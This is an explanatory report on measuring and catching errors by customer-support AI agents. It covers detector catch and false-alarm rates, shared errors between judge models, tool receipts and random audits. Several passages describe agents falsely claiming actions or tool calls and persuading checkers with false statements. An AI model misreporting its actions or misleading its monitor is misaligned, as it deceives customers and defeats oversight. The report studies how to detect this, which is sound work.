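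The measured error rate also depends on which model judges the answers. Given the same instructions and evidence, GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the trained agent's answers and GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 1.7% and Kimi K3 flagged 1.5%. A company that wants to know how often its agent is wrong would need people to label a sample of its answers.

Other tests on service conversations give less detail. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* that a judge ByteDance trained for its own customer service detected hallucinations with 82.6% accuracy on 5,000 labelled examples. The share of hallucinations it caught can't be worked out from accuracy alone. If 82.6% of the examples were free of hallucinations, a checker that passed every example would be just as accurate without catching any.

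*HalluDetect* tested adding a fact-checking step to a legal-help chatbot built on a small Llama model. The share of chats with a hallucination fell from 60% to 50%, and the number of model calls per response rose from two to four. All the percentages in the comparison are multiples of one thirtieth, so there may have been as few as 30 chats per version. The difference would then be only three chats, which could easily be due to chance.

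### Catch and false alarm rates on general benchmarks

The main public comparison of groundedness checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 test claims from eleven collections. The collections cover news, meetings, Wikipedia and long answers to questions, but not customer support. The leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of supported claims the checker passes, so guessing would score 50%.

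In mid-November 2026, the highest average on the leaderboard was 79.5%, for a decision model with 27 billion parameters. A version with 9 billion scored 77.8%, so a company loses little by using a model a third of the size. Progress at the top has been slow, as the general-purpose Qwen3-32B already scored 77.6% in *HalluGuard* (2025).

Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many of a checker's mistakes are missed errors and how many are false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson report both rates for GauntletScore, which checks each claim with two decision models and, in most cases, a larger general-purpose model. Do Rosario and Atef gave 495 of the benchmark's development claims to GPT-6 Astra and Jev, and both rates can be calculated from their published counts. Both papers come from companies that sell claim checking, though both teams released their individual predictions. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested checkers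 on 1,161 scientific peer reviews, 20 of which contained hallucinations.

| Checker | Test | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 29,320 claims | 77% | 18% |
| GauntletScore's larger model alone | 2,992 of those claims | 80% | 20% |
| GauntletScore's two decision models, each alone | 29,320 claims | 66–67% | 11–12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 495 claims | 86% | 27% |
| Jev | 495 claims | 77% | 18% |
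| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,161 peer reviews | 85% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 1,161 peer reviews | 100% | 22% |

Astra and Jev had almost the same balanced accuracy (73.8% and 73.3%, averaged over the eleven collections), but Jev let through 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14%. A company worried about promising refunds it doesn't owe might prefer Astra, even though it raises more false alarms.

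Claude Opus 4.7 has by far the best combination of catch rate and false alarm rate in the table, with three or four false alarms in more than 1,100 sound reviews. But it was tested on only 20 errors and caught 17, so the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is roughly 62% to 97%. Peer reviews are also very different from support replies, and none of the support tests had a false alarm rate nearly as low.

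When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the errors caught. The Qwen model in *HalluPeer* flagged 272 reviews to find the 20 bad ones. In the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, where about 8% of claims were unsupported, GauntletScore had a catch rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 15%. Both were better than its averages, but about two thirds of the claims it stopped were supported.

Most of these rates apply to single claims, and a reply usually contains several. If a checker wrongly flags 18% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 63% of fully correct replies with five claims (1 − 0.82⁵). The real share may be lower because the mistakes are probably not independent, but a company that blocked every reply with a flagged claim would still block many correct ones. Sending the draft back for a rewrite is milder than blocking it, though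 T-Tech's experiment suggests that rewrites can also lose useful content.

A company can use a checker's probabilities to decide which verdicts to accept and which claims to check again. When Do Rosario and Atef accepted only Jev's most confident verdicts, 97% of the claims it called supported were supported, up from 84%. But Jev was that confident about only 35% of the claims, so the rest would have needed another check. Sending the least certain 30% of claims to Astra cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and let through 19% of the unsupported ones. The team did not measure delay, and Parfenov writes only that Intercom's loop avoids "unreasonable latency cost". The speed figures above therefore cover only the small classifiers, the activation-based method and repeated sampling.

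Rewriting helps only with errors the checker flags. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers that people had marked as hallucinated, so the repair step never received them. Automatic judges assessed the repaired answers but often disagreed with one another, so the number of successful repairs is uncertain.

### Errors that the sources do not reveal

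A perfect comparison would still pass some harmful replies, because it can establish only that a reply agrees with the material the checker received.

**The source may be wrong or out of date.** The toilet paper company's mistyped email is one example. Companies can look for faults in their sources before customers find them. T-Tech did this by splitting 2,760 past replies from human staff into 8,680 factual claims and having a model compare them with the knowledge base and customer records. These sources fully supported only 74.8% of the claims. About half of the rest involved missing or incomplete customer data, and others revealed gaps in the documents. Editors filled one gap by adding a rule that a customer's status updates within 96 hours after the customer completes a promotion.

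On 100 examples, this search found 90% of the gaps, but a third of its flags were wrong, so editors had to review them. The share of checked statements with full support rose from 60% in the pilot to 76% after revisions, though the samples differed. Stoianov and colleagues caution that better coverage does not by itself show that the agent's answers improved. The method would also miss an outdated rule that human staff still repeat.

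**A true statement can mislead by leaving something out.** In NVIDIA's example, a customer asks whether she can return an item because it disappointed her. The agent replies that she may get a refund if the item is unused and unworn, unless it was a final sale. The reply scored 0.92 and passed, but it omits the policy's 30-day limit and the requirement to keep the original packaging and tags. A customer on day 40 could wrongly conclude that she still qualifies.

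The remedy is to give the checker a list of what a reply on each topic must include. T-Tech's judge had such rules and found the 40 omissions that the human reviewers missed. This is good evidence that a judge can detect omissions, although the paper gives no separate catch rate for them.

**A correct rule can be applied to the wrong customer.** T-Tech's referral programme treats the person who sends an invitation differently from the friend who accepts it. If the agent finds the inviter's bonus in a record and tells the friend that amount, the figure matches the record but the reply breaks the programme's rules. The checker needs the customer's role and records, as well as the general policy, to catch this error.

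The evidence from T-Tech is indirect, because the researchers used such rules to train the agent and did not test them as a check on replies before they were sent. When they penalised rule violations during training, the share of flagged answers fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. The judge's definition of a bad answer already included these violations, so the drop reflects better behaviour by that definition, but it doesn't show how many misapplied rules a live checker would catch.

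**The agent may promise something it has not done.** The remedy is to compare the reply with the log of tool calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) develops this idea into a working check. The software that runs the tools creates a signed receipt for each call, with the time, the result and key facts such as amounts. The agent cannot forge a receipt because it does not have the signing key. When it drafts a reply, it labels each claim with the receipt that supports it, and a program compares the claim with the receipt.

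Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of them with an inserted error. The program caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts, and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response. But the invented calls were easy to find because they carried identification numbers that matched no receipt. A support agent that writes "I've sent your refund" gives no such number, so the program would first have to recognise the sentence as a claim about an action. Models also left out the required labels in roughly 8% to 15% of responses, and the system treats all of those as unsupported.

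Receipts record only what has already happened, so they cannot show whether someone will call tomorrow as promised or whether a suggested fix will work. Gao and colleagues trained a judge to look for promises that go too far and other risky statements, such as admissions of liability. It was 91.7% accurate on labelled examples, but again there are no separate catch and false alarm rates. When a promise depends on a system, as with a callback, the company can have the agent confirm it to the customer only after the booking succeeds.

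## Whether a second model misses the same errors as the first

Every check described so far misses some errors, so a company might add another. Suppose it runs two checks that each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 80% of the errors the first missed, and together they catch 96%. If the second catches only 40% of those errors because it tends to miss the same ones as the first, together they catch 88%.

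The second check also stops more correct proposals. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of correct proposals, however much their misses overlap. Among 1,000 proposals with 50 errors, adding the second check would stop about 45 more correct proposals. It would also catch eight more errors if the misses are independent, or four if they overlap as above. The company could instead stop a proposal only when both checks object. If the checks are independent, that would lower the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but also lower the catch rate to 64%.

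Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. If two checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m_{12} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

For two checks that each miss 20%, this is 4% plus *ρ* times 16%. The 88% example therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

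An agent and a single checker can also make the same errors. If both misread a rule in the same way, the checker approves the agent's mistake. A catch rate measured on other models' errors would then overstate how many of this agent's errors the checker catches.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often one model would have corrected the other.

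Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

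Kim and colleagues also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, even when the models come from different companies. But accurate models make fewer errors, so the number they share can still fall. If two checks each went from missing 20% of errors to missing 10%, while the correlation between their misses rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of errors that both missed would drop from 8.8% to 5.5%. The second check would, however, catch 45% of what the first missed, down from 56%.

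Tests from 2026 still find shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about twice as many as the overlap between pairs of models would predict. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 17, which would look the same as a shared failure.

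The task in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is closer to a groundedness check. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether a text supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

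$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People also disagreed on many of these items, so judges should share fewer errors when they check answers against a clear refund policy.

Newer judges given narrower questions had less overlap in their errors. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked models whether a research report or a coding agent's log met one specific criterion. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had balanced accuracies between 85% and 95%, and their errors overlapped by only 16.1% and 20.6% in the two kinds of task. Independent errors would overlap even less at that accuracy, but one of these models could still catch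 many errors that another missed.

### What another vendor's model changes

Taking the checker from another vendor may do little to reduce the errors that both models miss, even though models from the same company or family tend to have similar training. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false statements. For this comparison, they read the verdicts from the models' internal activations instead of their written answers. Errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within them), and with another way of reading the activations it was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than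 whether they came from the same family.

Applying those two correlations to the example with an 80% catch rate gives a similar picture.

| Second check's catch rate | Correlation of misses | Errors both miss | Errors caught together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 93.7% |

Using a second checker from a different family adds less than two percentage points, while using a more accurate one from the same family adds about three and a half. Chen's results for 15 current models also suggest that family makes little difference. On a mixed set of questions, the correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them, and on a harder set they were 0.40 and 0.38.

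In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for checkers from other model families. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much more often an answer was right if the checker had accepted it. This gain was largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 73% to 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older models.

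Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed statements that neither had written, while Lu and colleagues' checkers judged answers written by other models. A model from another vendor may therefore help more when it checks the agent's answers than when it gives a second opinion on an existing checker's verdicts.

### Whether judges favour output like their own

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. A large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. This correlation does not establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

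Some of this apparent favouritism comes from judges not knowing the right answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier experiments in which judges chose between their own answer and another model's. Where the judge's own answer was worse, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from a third model. If the judge still chose the poor answer just as often, it wasn't favouring itself. On average, this uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant once it was accounted for. Some models still showed a smaller bias.

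A support checker usually accepts or rejects one proposal instead of choosing between two. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of decision with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the question again didn't help much, because it repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. The models apparently misread the image in the same way twice. A support checker that repeated a misreading like this would miss the error even if it didn't favor its own style.

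### When the source or the policy text is wrong

Using another vendor's model as the checker does not help when both models read a source that contains the mistake. Who Gives A Crap's email was mistyped, so any checker that read it accurately would have approved the reply about 24 rolls. Checking the subscription in the company's database would have exposed the error, provided the record was right.

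Policy text can also cause errors that depend on the model reading it. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested agents that plan responses to computer security incidents. Adding the same policy text to the instructions raised Claude's rate of rule violations from 36% to 87% and lowered GPT's from 54% to 47%. Incident response is far from customer support, but the result is a reason to test a policy separately with each model that will apply it.

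An LLM judge sometimes misapplies a policy even when the text is clear. In *PROBE* (2026), which audits agents that use tools, two of the researchers labelled 208 cases under four policies and disagreed on only one. The judge flagged 77% of the 207 agreed cases as violations, while the researchers flagged 20%. The published counts imply that it caught 38 of 42 violations but raised false alarms in 121 of 165 acceptable cases. The team rescored everything with fixed rules in code.

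Rules written in code apply the same interpretation of a policy every time, while a judge's interpretation can vary. But if the programmer or model that writes the code misunderstands the policy, the same mistake recurs in every conversation. One safeguard is to write the rules in two different formal languages and investigate any disagreement between the versions. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this on programming tasks. The rate at which two faulty versions shared the same error fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. This method wouldn't reveal an exception missing from the policy itself, because two faithful translations would both omit it.

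### When the agent's account persuades the checker

PolicyGuard missed two errors in the airline test, both because of false statements by the agent. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges also overrated an agent's success by about 20 percentage points when its reasoning was persuasive. A company can show the checker the conversation without the agent's reasoning.

The checker can ignore the agent's account of facts that the company's systems record, as LeanGuard does. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to programs that judge finished tasks. Each program compares the database before and after the task, and uses the conversation only for things the database cannot show, such as whether the customer consented.

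The researchers tested this on 58 tasks from τ²-bench. A model wrote a checking program for each task, and the researchers scored how well the programs' verdicts agreed with the official ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the same model and coding tool, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.79 when they added the evidence rules, a library of requirements that task descriptions leave out, and general advice on writing checks. This is direct evidence from simulated customer service that a checker can improve without a change of model. However, it does not show how much of the gain came from the database comparison, and the researchers had developed their method partly on these tasks. The comparison also works only after the agent has acted, so it could catch a false claim that a refund is on its way but not prevent a wrong refund.

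### When a similar or cheaper checker still helps

A checker does not need to do the agent's whole job. To settle a refund request, the agent has to question the customer, find the order and choose among several rules. A checker may only have to determine whether the order is less than 30 days old and whether the customer said yes. Even a model that often loses track of the whole request might answer those questions reliably.

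This advantage depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from checking in mathematics and logic puzzles, where testing a solution can take much less work than finding one. Gains were smaller for factual questions, because the checker needed the same facts as the model that answered. In support work, comparing a date with a deadline resembles the puzzles, while deciding whether an exception exists is more like the factual questions, unless the company gives the checker the current list of exceptions.

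Small models can handle many narrow checks. In Peng and colleagues' test, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had a balanced accuracy of 88.1% on research reports, compared with 94.7% for the best model. On the coding logs, which were about seven times as long, its balanced accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 89.4% for the best model. A small checker may therefore do better when given the relevant order and rule than when given a long record of everything the agent did.

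Prompting a model in several ways can also help it find errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models missed more errors than leading ones, by 13.3 percentage points on average. With a varied set of prompts, one small model found 137 of 140 errors, though another found only 90. These counts don't measure how many correct proofs the same prompts would reject.

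Jin and colleagues had some success asking the model to look for one visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, rather than asking whether the whole answer was right. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. For a support agent, the equivalent would be to ask the checking model for the delivery date before revealing whether the agent had proposed a full or half refund.

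The best support for this approach in customer service comes from PolicyGuard, where a separate checker built on the agent's own model helped more than self-review, and a cheaper checker kept half of the gain. When Kang and colleagues used the small GPT 5.4-mini as both agent and checker, the share of airline tasks it completed in all four trials rose from 20% to 36%. However, they always paired an agent and checker from the same vendor, so they did not test whether another vendor's model would have caught more errors. The evidence for choosing a checker from a different model family comes from tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

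A company can measure how often two checkers miss the same errors by running both on its past mistakes and counting those that both miss. If it has no labelled mistakes, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each checker about two opposite statements, such as "this order qualifies for a refund" and "this order does not qualify". If both checkers accept both statements, they share an error. In the researchers' tests of written verdicts, such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of shared errors. The method missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

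## What companies report from live systems

DoorDash, LinkedIn, Meituan and several vendors have published results from support agents in live service. Many report large improvements, but none reports a catch rate, which is the share of real errors that a check stops. The improvements with the clearest explanation came from giving the agent better information, which prevented errors instead of catching them.

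### DoorDash's two-step check

*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fullest company accounts of a live check. It dates from September 2024, when models were weaker and checking cost more. It describes a chatbot for DoorDash couriers who have problems during a delivery. The chatbot finds relevant help articles and drafts an answer from them. Some drafts contained outdated or false claims about DoorDash, often because the model's training data included discussions on sites such as Reddit and Quora.

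DoorDash first tested a more sophisticated checker, but it slowed replies and processed so much text that the company found it too expensive. The replacement has two steps. A program compares the draft reply with passages from the help articles, and the draft goes to the courier if it matches them closely. Otherwise, an LLM judge reads the draft, the articles and the conversation, and assesses whether the draft is grounded, coherent and within company rules. When the judge rejects a draft, the system can write and check another, or transfer the courier to a person. Few drafts were problematic, so DoorDash could escalate them and still automate most conversations.

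This check blocks a draft only if both steps flag it. The judge reviews only drafts that the first step flags for differing from the article's wording, so it can approve a correct answer that is phrased differently but never sees an error that is phrased like the article. For example, if an article says that couriers can drop an order without penalty before they reach the restaurant, and the draft says "after", the draft would probably be sent to the courier without the judge reviewing it.

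Jia and colleagues report that the check cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't give the starting rates, the number of conversations or the method of counting. A 90% fall could be from 10% of replies to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. If DoorDash used the judge itself to count hallucinations, the figures would leave out every error the judge missed. They also don't say how many correct drafts the check blocked.

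A 90% catch rate would be high for this design. To reach it, the similarity test would have to flag about 95% of the hallucinations, and the judge would have to reject about 95% of those. In the tests on written replies described earlier, judges built on much newer models caught 74% to 86%. DoorDash's errors may have been easier to catch, since a claim picked up from Reddit probably reads very differently from a help article.

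### Preventing errors before release

By January 2026, DoorDash was trying to reduce errors in a newer chatbot, which sometimes misread a field or suggested a policy that did not exist. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chatbot received a large amount of raw data about each case, and the team suspected that irrelevant data was misleading the model. They added a layer that condenses the record into a structured summary, the "case state". For a late order, this summary might contain the promised time, the actual time and any refund already paid, instead of dozens of log entries.

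The team built a simulator to find a good format for the summary. One language model plays a customer whose story and temperament come from a real transcript, while mock tools supply details such as the delivery status. An LLM judge marks each conversation as pass or fail. The team had labelled sample conversations by hand and revised the judge's prompt until its verdicts matched the labels closely enough. They could run more than 200 conversations in under five minutes, and tried dozens of formats and prompts. Some early summaries left out details the agent needed, and others were still too cluttered.

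Hallucinations in simulation fell by 90%, and Warne and colleagues write that this result carried over into production, but they give no live error rates. DoorDash releases such changes through an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, and then runs the same evaluations on live conversations. The team had spent many rounds improving the chatbot's score with this judge, so any errors the judge tends to fail to detect could be missing from both the simulated and the live results. The two 90% figures from DoorDash can't be compared, because they come from different chatbots and perhaps different definitions of a hallucination.

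*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined why a second company's deployed support agent gave wrong answers, and found the errors at a similar point. On 309 past questions, the search placed the right help entry among its top 50 results 97% of the time, but the ranking step put it first only 56% of the time. Switching the language model that made the final choice changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The team therefore trained a better ranking model, which put the right entry first for 79% of questions in a later test, up from 69%.

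After launch, reviewers assessed equal-sized samples of live conversations from the new and older systems. They judged 89.5% of the new system's conversations accurate, compared with 79.0% of the older system's. The error rate therefore fell by half, from 21.0% to 10.5%, although some of the difference may come from the questions in each sample. Published figures for how often a live support agent is wrong are rare.

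Unlike a check, prevention improves every reply, blocks no correct ones and needs no second model to approve each draft. It also makes a check less worthwhile, because there are fewer errors left to catch but the check still blocks about as many correct replies. A company whose agent rarely makes mistakes might limit the check to refunds and other replies where a mistake is expensive. Some checking would still be useful, because DoorDash designed its summaries around failures it already knew about, and a new policy or a faulty summary can introduce others.

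### What vendors publish about their checks

Vendors describe their live checks but publish little about how well they work. Axios reported in December 2024 that Sierra had introduced "supervisor agents" (*These tech executives want to support AI agents with more AI*). Sierra says in *Confidence in every conversation* that these supervisors review each reply as the agent generates it, verify facts, enforce policy, and correct the agent or escalate. Separate "monitors" review every conversation for coherence, repetition, factual grounding and sentiment.

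According to Bae, Decagon's test for manipulative customers runs while the agent is drafting, to save time, but its hallucination check has to wait for the finished message. Decagon's clients can also replay past conversations with a new version of their agent before releasing it. Intercom offers scored simulations before release and monitors that assess every live conversation.

Intercom claims on its product page that Fin resolves 76% of conversations on average and that Fin's current model produces 16.5% fewer hallucinations than the previous one. That reduction would lower a 1% hallucination rate to about 0.84%. Because the figure compares two models, it does not measure how much Fin's final check on each answer helps. Intercom did test a check on 148 known hallucinations, but it had used that same check to find some of them.

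These are all companies' claims about products they sell. They make it plausible that live checks are common, but a buyer cannot use them to estimate how many errors would still reach customers. The buyer could ask the vendor to run the check on conversations the buyer's own staff have labelled.

Tests on prepared examples can at least measure both missed problems and false alarms. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. Its developers test the reply check on customer messages paired with good and bad responses, and the incoming-message check on thousands of attacks and harmless examples. These tests cover only the kinds of error that the developers thought to include.

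### Comparisons on live traffic

LinkedIn ran a randomised experiment on live support traffic, but it tested a redesigned system as a whole. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) assigned half of the users to the original agent, which had a handwritten prompt and a fixed search process. The other half got an agent that decides when to search and uses prompts that a program repeatedly rewrites and tests. Over two weeks, the share of questions resolved without a person rose from 33.7% to 42.7% for product and technical questions, and from 61.9% to 66.6% for cancellations.

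Neither measure counts wrong answers, so a user who believes a false answer and leaves would count as a success. Satisfaction scores and thumbs-down ratings did not get worse, which is some evidence that users did not notice more errors.

LinkedIn measured hallucinations only offline. Simpler versions of the agent hallucinated in 4.8% to 6.2% of responses, and the full version in fewer than 0.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to instructions that make the agent rely on retrieved articles, so this is also an example of prevention. The test replayed only 100 support interactions, several times each, and an LLM judge scored the responses. On another 100 chats, the judge's assessments matched human labels 87% of the time, which is too low to establish an error rate of one in a thousand.

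*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares two models in live service at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own. A language model screens the smaller model's finished conversations around the clock and ranks the suspicious ones. Further steps gather evidence and independently review the verdict, without information that could reveal how others rated the conversation. The company then determines whether the model, its instructions or a tool caused each confirmed fault, and trains the model only on the faults that the model caused.

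After five rounds of training, the smaller model had confirmed faults in 2.0% of 559 simulated cases, down from 6.4%, while GPT-5.4 had them in 4.6%. In live service, customer satisfaction with the smaller model rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, but chance could easily explain the final lead (*p* = 0.47). Customers were not clearly more satisfied with the smaller model despite its lower fault rate in simulation, possibly because many of them don't notice errors.

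The same study shows why fault rates alone are not enough to judge an agent. One training method produced a model with confirmed faults in only 1.9% of cases, slightly fewer than the version Keeta deployed, but the model trained this way handed customers to a person in its first turn and completed just 15.1% of cases.

At Airbnb, human support staff check each of an AI system's suggestions and decide whether to adopt it. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption rose by 4.5% and helpfulness by 8.4% after the team fed those decisions back into the system. These figures do not show how many wrong suggestions the staff accepted.

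None of these experiments compared the same agent with and without a check on separate groups of customers. That comparison would show how a check affects complaints, waiting times and repeat contacts. A company can measure the catch rate without withholding the check from anyone, but someone has to read the replies that passed.

### Finding the errors that passed

A company cannot calculate what share of errors its check catches from the stopped replies alone. Suppose a check stops 2,000 of 100,000 replies, and staff confirm that 1,000 of those were wrong. If the other 98,000 replies contain 100 errors, the check caught 91% of all errors. If they contain 9,000, it caught 10%. The company's records of stopped replies would be the same in both cases. Complaints reveal some of the missed errors, but only those that customers notice and report.

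Automatic monitoring of every conversation doesn't solve this problem. It covers all the replies that passed the live check, but the monitor is usually another language model, which may miss the same errors. And because few of those replies are wrong, most of the monitor's alarms may be false.

The remedy is for people to review a random sample of the replies that passed. If a share *p* of those replies is wrong, the chance of finding no error in *n* randomly chosen ones is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To rule out an error rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the sample must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

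$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A company has to review 2,995 passed replies and find no errors before it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of passed replies are wrong. If the reviewers find any errors, the sample has to be larger.

| Errors found in the sample | Replies needed to show a rate below 1% | Replies needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
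|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The same calculation applies to tests before release. Warne and colleagues mention a 99.9% pass rate as a possible target for some behaviours. Two hundred simulated conversations without a failure would show only that the pass rate is above about 98.5%.

The audit's 0.1% is the share of passed replies that were wrong, so the catch rate also depends on how many of the agent's drafts were wrong to begin with. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, a 0.1% result means the check catches about 98% of the errors. If only 0.2% are wrong, it means the check catches about half.

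To estimate the catch rate, the company also has to sample the drafts that the check stopped. Suppose the check stops 4,000 of 100,000 drafts, and reviewers find that 60% of a random sample of the stopped drafts are wrong, suggesting that the check caught about 2,400 errors. If reviewers also find six errors in a sample of 3,000 passed replies, or 0.2%, then about 190 errors got through. The estimated catch rate is 93%, and the estimated false alarm rate is 1.6%. Because the estimate of missed errors is based on only six cases, the catch rate could plausibly be from 85% to 97%.

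The sample must be random. Jiang and colleagues inspect the most suspicious conversations, along with some borderline and low-scoring ones to find new kinds of fault. They calculate the fault rate by dividing the confirmed faults by all conversations, including those they never fully inspected, so they describe the result as a lower bound on the true rate. To estimate the true rate from this mixed sample, a company would have to weight each group correctly.

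Replies from the same conversation often share an error, so it is safer to sample one reply per conversation. The result also becomes outdated when the company changes the model, the prompt or the policy. A sample of 3,000 replies would probably not include an error that occurs once in 50,000. If such an error could be very expensive, as with a large refund, the company should review every action of that type.

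The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they notice only 80%, the company needs about 3,750 replies without a detected error to make the same claim. DoorDash had the main parts of such an audit in place in 2024, when a team read random transcripts and compared its findings with those of the automated monitors, but Jia and colleagues do not report the results.

### Checking old conversations against new rules

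Sometimes a company discovers a problem late and wants to know which past conversations it affected. Having a model reread every conversation for each new question is expensive. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper method. A language model reads each conversation once and writes a factual account, called a ledger, of what the agent did, with amounts, recipients and results. It does this without knowing which rules the company will later want to check. When a new rule arrives, a second model compares it with the ledgers alone.

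The researchers tried this on 300 airline and retail conversations from τ-bench. Checking seven rules one at a time with the ledger took about 13,500 tokens (the small units of text that models process) per conversation, including those used to write the ledger, compared with 29,700 for rereading the conversation each time. The ledger used fewer tokens from the second rule on. A company that knows all its rules in advance can check them in a single reading, which may remove most of the saving.

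The ledgers did not reduce accuracy on rules about a single action, such as a ban on cancelling reservations. Given one conversation that broke the rule and one that didn't, the model rated the offending one as more suspicious 94% of the time when it read ledgers and 83% of the time when it reread the conversations. A simple script that lists the tool calls scored 96%, although it had some call details that the models lacked. But the script did no better than guessing on rules that combine several facts, such as a $100 limit on total charges or refunds. On those rules, a larger model that reread the conversations did better than the model reading ledgers.

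These scores measure ranking, and the share of violations caught can be much lower. In a test of general office work, the ledger method caught 60% of violations of rules that combine several facts when the researchers limited false alarms to 10%. The method could therefore help a company find affected customers, but it could not replace the random audit.

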